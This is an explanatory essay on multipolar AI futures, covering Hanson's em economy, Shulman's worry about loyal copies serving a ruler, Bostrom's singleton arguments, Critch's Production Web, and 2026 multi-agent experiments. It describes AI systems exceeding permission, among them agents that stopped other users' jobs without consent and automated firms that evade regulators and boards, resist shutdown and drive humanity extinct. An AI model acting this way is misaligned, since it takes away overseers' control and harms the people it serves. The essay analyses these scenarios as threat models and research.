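Cheap copying pushes wages down towards the cost of running an em. Suppose an em programmer costs $2 an hour to run and programmers earn $50. Each copy earns a surplus of $48 an hour, so people make more of them. If a million copies push the wage down to $20, another copy still earns a surplus of $18, so copying continues until the wage is close to $2. If cheaper computers then cut the running cost to $1 an hour, competition will push the wage towards $1.

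Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about human populations in 1798. Human wages can stay well above subsistence for a long time because raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, but an em can be copied very quickly. The argument depends on competition, because anyone who controlled all the good programmers could limit the number of copies and keep the wage up. Ems living at subsistence needn't be miserable, since they can have pleasant virtual surroundings and never go hungry, though Hanson expects them to work most of the time.

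Hanson expects most ems, which are computer emulations of human brains, to descend from a few hundred highly productive people, because employers would mostly copy whoever was best at each job. He also expects the economy to double about every month, because factories could produce new workers as fast as they produced computers. He thinks this era might last only a year or two, but a typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a person, so it could seem like a thousand years or more to the ems.

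Biological humans would lose nearly all their jobs. But they would start out owning most of the world's wealth, and those with investments could become very rich. If $1,000 in shares kept pace with the economy, it would be worth about $4 million after a year. People without savings would have to rely on charity, government support or insurance bought beforehand.

Hanson expects a world of competing clans and cities. A clan is all the copies of one person. Its members know one another's strengths and weaknesses unusually well, so he expects them to trust one another and to bargain with employers as a group. Clans would compete for work, much as firms do now. Fast ems would also crowd into dense cities, because communication delays feel longer to them. A signal takes at least 10 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres, which feels like 10 seconds to an em that thinks a thousand times as fast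 as a human.

However, much of the book works out what would follow from strong competition, and Hanson largely assumes that competition will continue. He gave reasons for this in "Emulations Go Foom", a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He expected dozens of groups to try to build ems once it became cheap enough. News of the first success would attract enormous investment, and he doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He thought the leading nation might dominate the world as Britain did after the industrial revolution, but he didn't expect it to rule everyone.

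### Loyal copies could serve a single ruler

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the long-term effects of AI, objected in the discussion under that post. He argued that the first group to succeed could choose a few experts who shared its ideology and make millions of copies of them. This would give the group a vast workforce that began with the same aims, unlike hired people, who have aims of their own. The copies could buy up computers, improve the technology, make deals with governments and monitor whole populations. Shulman thought copying could produce larger and more united cartels than any before.

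A state trying to take control of the world could use obedient copies in the same way, to staff its army and police. Rulers today have to worry that soldiers will refuse orders or that a general will stage a coup. In a 2010 paper, Shulman pointed out that the owner of an em could test its loyalty, save a copy, and keep returning to the saved version before experience had changed the running one much.

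This is a serious problem for Hanson, because the trust that makes a clan an effective competitor would also make it effective for conquest. But it doesn't show that one state would win, since two rivals with loyal armies of ems might hold each other back. Shulman's argument implies that a lead would be more dangerous, so even a one-year lead could matter a great deal if the economy started doubling every month before the followers caught up.

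By late 2026 it looked unlikely that ems would come first, because nobody was building the strongest AI models by scanning brains. This removes the basis for much of Hanson's account of how ems would live, which relies on ems having human minds. But his argument about wages needs only cheap copies that can do the work. If many companies sell AI agents that can do a job, competition should push the price towards the cost of computing, and a person who does the same job can't charge much more for long. The agents' owners would receive the payments, as there would be no em to earn a wage.

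The change also makes Shulman's objection harder to dismiss. A state that wanted loyal ems would first have to find suitable people to scan, but AI companies already train their models to follow instructions and can run as many copies as their computers allow. The training is unreliable, though, and copies of the same model would share its faults, so if a ruler depended on an army of them, they could all fail at once.

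## Would a world of many powerful AIs be safe, and would it last?

Bostrom took up this question in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. He warned that a society of competing superintelligences might be neither attractive nor long-lasting.

### What would happen to people?

Bostrom starts from an economy like Hanson's, in which owners can copy machine workers cheaply and competition pushes wages down to the cost of running a machine. He compares human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and only 2 million by the early 1950s. The population then recovered to nearly 10 million, mainly because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure. People might likewise keep some jobs because customers prefer a human.

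The economist Tyler Cowen expects many such jobs. In remarks quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, a later post from Grace's reading group, he predicts that people who work well with smart machines will become very rich and hire others as coaches, companions and personal servants. But the post argues that machines must eventually replace human workers rather than make them more productive.

Unlike horses, people own capital and can organise politically. Wages have long made up about 70% of world income, and the owners of capital receive the rest. If machines did all the work, the economy would be far larger and almost all income would go to owners. As in Hanson's em economy, people with investments could become very rich, and people without them would need support. In Denmark and Sweden, about 30% of people report owing more than they own, but Bostrom thinks a single country could afford to support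 everyone on Earth.

Population growth is harder to deal with, because digital minds could double their numbers in minutes. If every new mind received a share of common wealth, the groups that copied themselves fastest would take more and more of it, until most minds lived at subsistence. Moving into space wouldn't solve this, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000 of the expansion, that volume would increase at most eightfold, while a population that doubled every century would grow 1,024-fold.

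Groups that had to support their own copies could stay rich by limiting their numbers. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, one participant suggested giving each family of copies a fixed number of votes and a basic income, however many members it had. Another replied that families who spent their wealth on living well would still have to defend it against families who spent everything on work and competition. An authority strong enough to protect them all would be a singleton. Grace, however, thought biological humans would do quite well if they owned some capital, kept most of it safe from theft and trickery, and didn't multiply too much.

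Competition might also remove what makes minds valuable. An em could save money by hiring specialised software to do its arithmetic, then its talking, and eventually its decision-making. Ems that kept doing their own thinking would cost more and might be outcompeted. The result could be an enormously productive society in which nobody is conscious, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children". He offers this only as a possibility, because mental abilities may work best when bundled, as they are in people. Ngo's point that one system can use the same understanding for many tasks gives some reason to expect bundling, but a system with bundled abilities might still not be conscious.

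### How could many powers become one?

Bostrom thinks a second technological leap could produce a winner even if the first did not. Two projects might reach superintelligence three days apart, with neither able to defeat the other. If their machines then did research a thousand times as fast as people, a three-day lead would equal about eight years of human research. A breakthrough might then give the leader a decisive advantage. The leader might also fear retaliation less, because it could restore digital minds from backups after an attack. But if spies and leaks spread discoveries as quickly as the machines made them, a short lead would give no more advantage than it does now.

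Organisations might also grow until only one was left. Large firms and states lose a lot of effort to office politics and supervision, because their members have interests of their own. Shulman argued that "superorganisms", groups of ems willing to sacrifice themselves for their clan, would avoid these losses. Bostrom extended the argument to any AIs that share a goal, whether or not they are copies. The argument is a good reason to expect larger organisations, though not necessarily a single one.

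The powers could instead unite by treaty, since all of them would gain from avoiding wars and arms races. They would need ways to catch and punish cheats. Lie detectors might help, but a leader could order a secret weapons programme, have the memory of the order erased, and then pass the test. For enforcement, Bostrom suggests that the parties could jointly design an agency strong enough to overrule any of them. This agency would in effect be a singleton.

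They might still fail to agree on how to share the gains. A machine that could bind itself irrevocably might announce that it would reject any deal giving it less than 99% of the benefit. The others would have to accept 1% or get nothing, unless they had already bound themselves to refuse unfair offers. If both sides had made such commitments, the result might be no treaty, or a war. Bostrom thinks a treaty could create a singleton almost immediately after superintelligence arrives, but he admits he can't tell how such bargaining would go.

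### Critch's Production Web

Critch is more worried about what happens while the world stays divided. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls this a **robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP)**, a process that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. He adds that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

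His main example is a story called the Production Web:

1. Competing companies sell AI software that advises managers, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind.
2. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and other industries begin trading mostly with one another. With the help of robot factories, they eventually need nothing from anyone else.
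3. Software and robots replace nearly all of these firms' workers, who leave with generous payments. Everyone enjoys very cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the firms are doing harm.
4. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies. Regulators can no longer follow what they are doing, and even their own boards can't tell whether they are serving people or just keeping them happy.
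5. People realise that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the factories, which are too well defended to shut down.
6. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Humanity dies out.

Critch then changes the details, but every version has the same pressure to produce more, and faster, and the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand better reports, but firms move to countries with looser rules. Stricter countries then have to relax theirs or lose influence. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency spread through the economy within a year and then start covering the Earth with factories.

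He also describes a "flash war". Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, which starts a war that kills everyone. This can happen whether the system launches the weapons itself or a human officer follows orders to act on its warning. Making the systems more reliable would reduce the risk, and so would ending the standoff.

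This is why Critch thinks it may not be enough to align each AI separately. If one company repairs or shuts down a dangerous system, its competitors still face the same pressure, and one of them can take its place. He wants both safer AIs and institutions that make competition less intense. An otherwise admiring commenter objected that Critch assumes firms will always adopt whatever is most efficient, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may refuse to deal with machines.

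### Would aligned AIs let this happen?

Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff himself, asked in the comments why the firms' own shareholders do so badly. He argued that an aligned firm could automate, compete and grow as fast as any other while still using its wealth as its owners wanted. If they were running out of oxygen, it would try to get them some. He considers a system clearly misaligned if it keeps its board content while leading the board members to their deaths. On this reading, Critch's story is mostly about a failure to align individual AIs.

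Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his story, a board at first meets often with its AI chief executive to check that the AI is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back, perhaps against the AI's advice. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but they can't reach an agreement. Small departures from what people want then add up. Critch pointed out that 1 to the power of a million is still 1, whereas 0.9999 to the power of a million is practically zero. That comparison assumes that the errors multiply and that nobody corrects them along the way, but an aligned AI would presumably help people correct them.

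Another commenter thought the disagreement might be about how hard the checks are. If a small team could fix the system in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned and the board's haste is mostly to blame. If the checks take a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

Shulman argued that governments would intervene. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced over $54 trillion of a world output of about $130 trillion, and that AI and computing were even more concentrated. Major powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries over matters far less serious than human extinction. If their leaders had AI advisers, the advisers would only need to be honest to tell them that they and everyone else were about to die. Shulman thought the powers were few enough to strike a bargain and rich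 enough to bear its costs. He made an exception for a world where tiny firms or countries could match the superpowers' AI or weapons before anyone stopped them. He also granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

Critch answered that the danger could grow too gradually to prompt a bargain. Suppose two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficiency and power emerges within A, and its automated companies make A more productive. The change is too subtle for leaders to call a meeting about it. By the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders can no longer rein in the subculture, so B encourages a similar one to keep up. The AIs may do exactly what the people in these subcultures ask, but those people don't care much about preserving humanity, and eventually they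 lose control as well.

Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest in future influence. Critch suggested that these people would often do so by funding or copying the power-seekers, who could then cooperate easily because they all wanted the same thing. Christiano doubted this too. An American manufacturer that gave its secrets to Chinese rivals would lose business to one that sold them, so it is unclear why the most competitive firms would help one another at their countries' expense. Critch had no clear example of such cooperation. This gap in his account matters less if AIs are imperfectly aligned, because then even firms that are hostile to one another could all move away from what people want.

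At the time, Critch put the chance of human extinction this century through a race of this kind at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. He said both numbers had fallen significantly over the previous three years. In 2024 he gave a much higher estimate, which superseded them.

### What does it cost to look after people?

Christiano also argued that protecting human values would cost little. In his example, the average investor saves 99% of their income, and someone who spends more on human needs saves 95%. He estimated that the second person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

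The exact figure depends on how wealth grows. If growth is continuous and proportional to the savings rate, the fraction of the original share that remains is

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

If instead all assets double in each period and people then save part of the total, the careful person's wealth grows 1.9 times per period and the average person's grows 1.98 times. The economy takes about 13.5 periods to grow 10,000-fold, by which time the careful person has (1.9/1.98)^13.5, or about 57%, of their original share. Christiano's "half" is therefore roughly right, though slightly less favorable to his argument than this result.

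The next table uses the continuous version.

| Savings rate (average 99%) | Share remaining | Growth in own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300 times |
| 50% | 1% | 105 times |

Even someone who spends half their income ends up 105 times as rich. People could pay for food, clean air and much else and still remain competitive, as long as they kept control of their investments. This is a strong reply to the claim that competition must eliminate everything except production.

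It is a weaker reply to Critch's worry that ruthless companies would be more productive. Someone who saved as much as everyone else but earned returns 10% lower would keep about 40% of their share over the same period. If their returns were half as high, they would keep 1%. The calculation also assumes that owners keep what is legally theirs. Christiano thought competition was most likely to do harm through war, insecure property or a race to claim space, and a person with 1% of their former share would struggle to resist any of these.

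Jan Kulveit and colleagues broadened Critch's argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, leaders have less reason to listen to citizens, even if no AI tries to seize power. People who lose their economic importance may then find it harder to defend their political rights. Christiano's question applies here too, because people with aligned AIs could ask them for help before losing their influence. That would help less if people had no powerful AI of their own, or if their government controlled the ones they used.

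### How groups of AI agents behave now

Experiments can test a small part of this debate, namely whether AI agents that each do their own job reasonably well can produce a bad result together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator agent that served every user. It used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a budget for running AI jobs, programmers trying to get fixes into a software release, urgent patients booking places at a full clinic, and groups arranging shared meals or trips. The users' requests differed but left room for useful compromises.

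The table gives the results for two of Anthropic's models when the agents in a team could message one another. The scores are percentages of the best achievable outcome.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

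In the fourth setting, the coordinator followed a particular user's request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did. Agents that could not message one another did much worse in the research setting, reaching only 7% and 2% of the best outcome.

Some of the failures look like competition. In the research setting, agents built on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But many of the failures were more mundane. As research teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. When agents arranged meals and trips, the user's request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but it had often not arrived by the time that agent committed.

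Agents can also interfere with one another when they want the same thing. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each had to send a job to one of two places, A or B. A could handle six jobs and B could handle two. The agents had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's choices. After they learned that A was working again, all nine Haiku agents chose A in all 24 trials, so they completed six jobs each time and left B idle. Each agent's choice was sensible given what it had learned, but if each had chosen A at random with 75% probability, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

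Groups of AI agents may behave less ethically as well as less efficiently. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents in simulated firms got better business results than single agents but acted less ethically, even though each agent had been trained to be aligned. This result is closer to Critch's worry than a badly shared budget, because a firm has an obvious reason to use the more effective team.

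Many of the problems that Paliskara and colleagues found were easy to fix. In the clinic, three extra instructions, such as to book the patient before ending the call, raised Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. When agents were arranging meals and trips, blocking the final order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45% for trying again. In the research setting, with a team lead directing the other agents and instructions to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams still did not. These fixes support Christiano's and Shulman's view that many coordination failures are avoidable, but the researchers could impose them on everyone, whereas rival companies and governments would have to agree on who could impose them.
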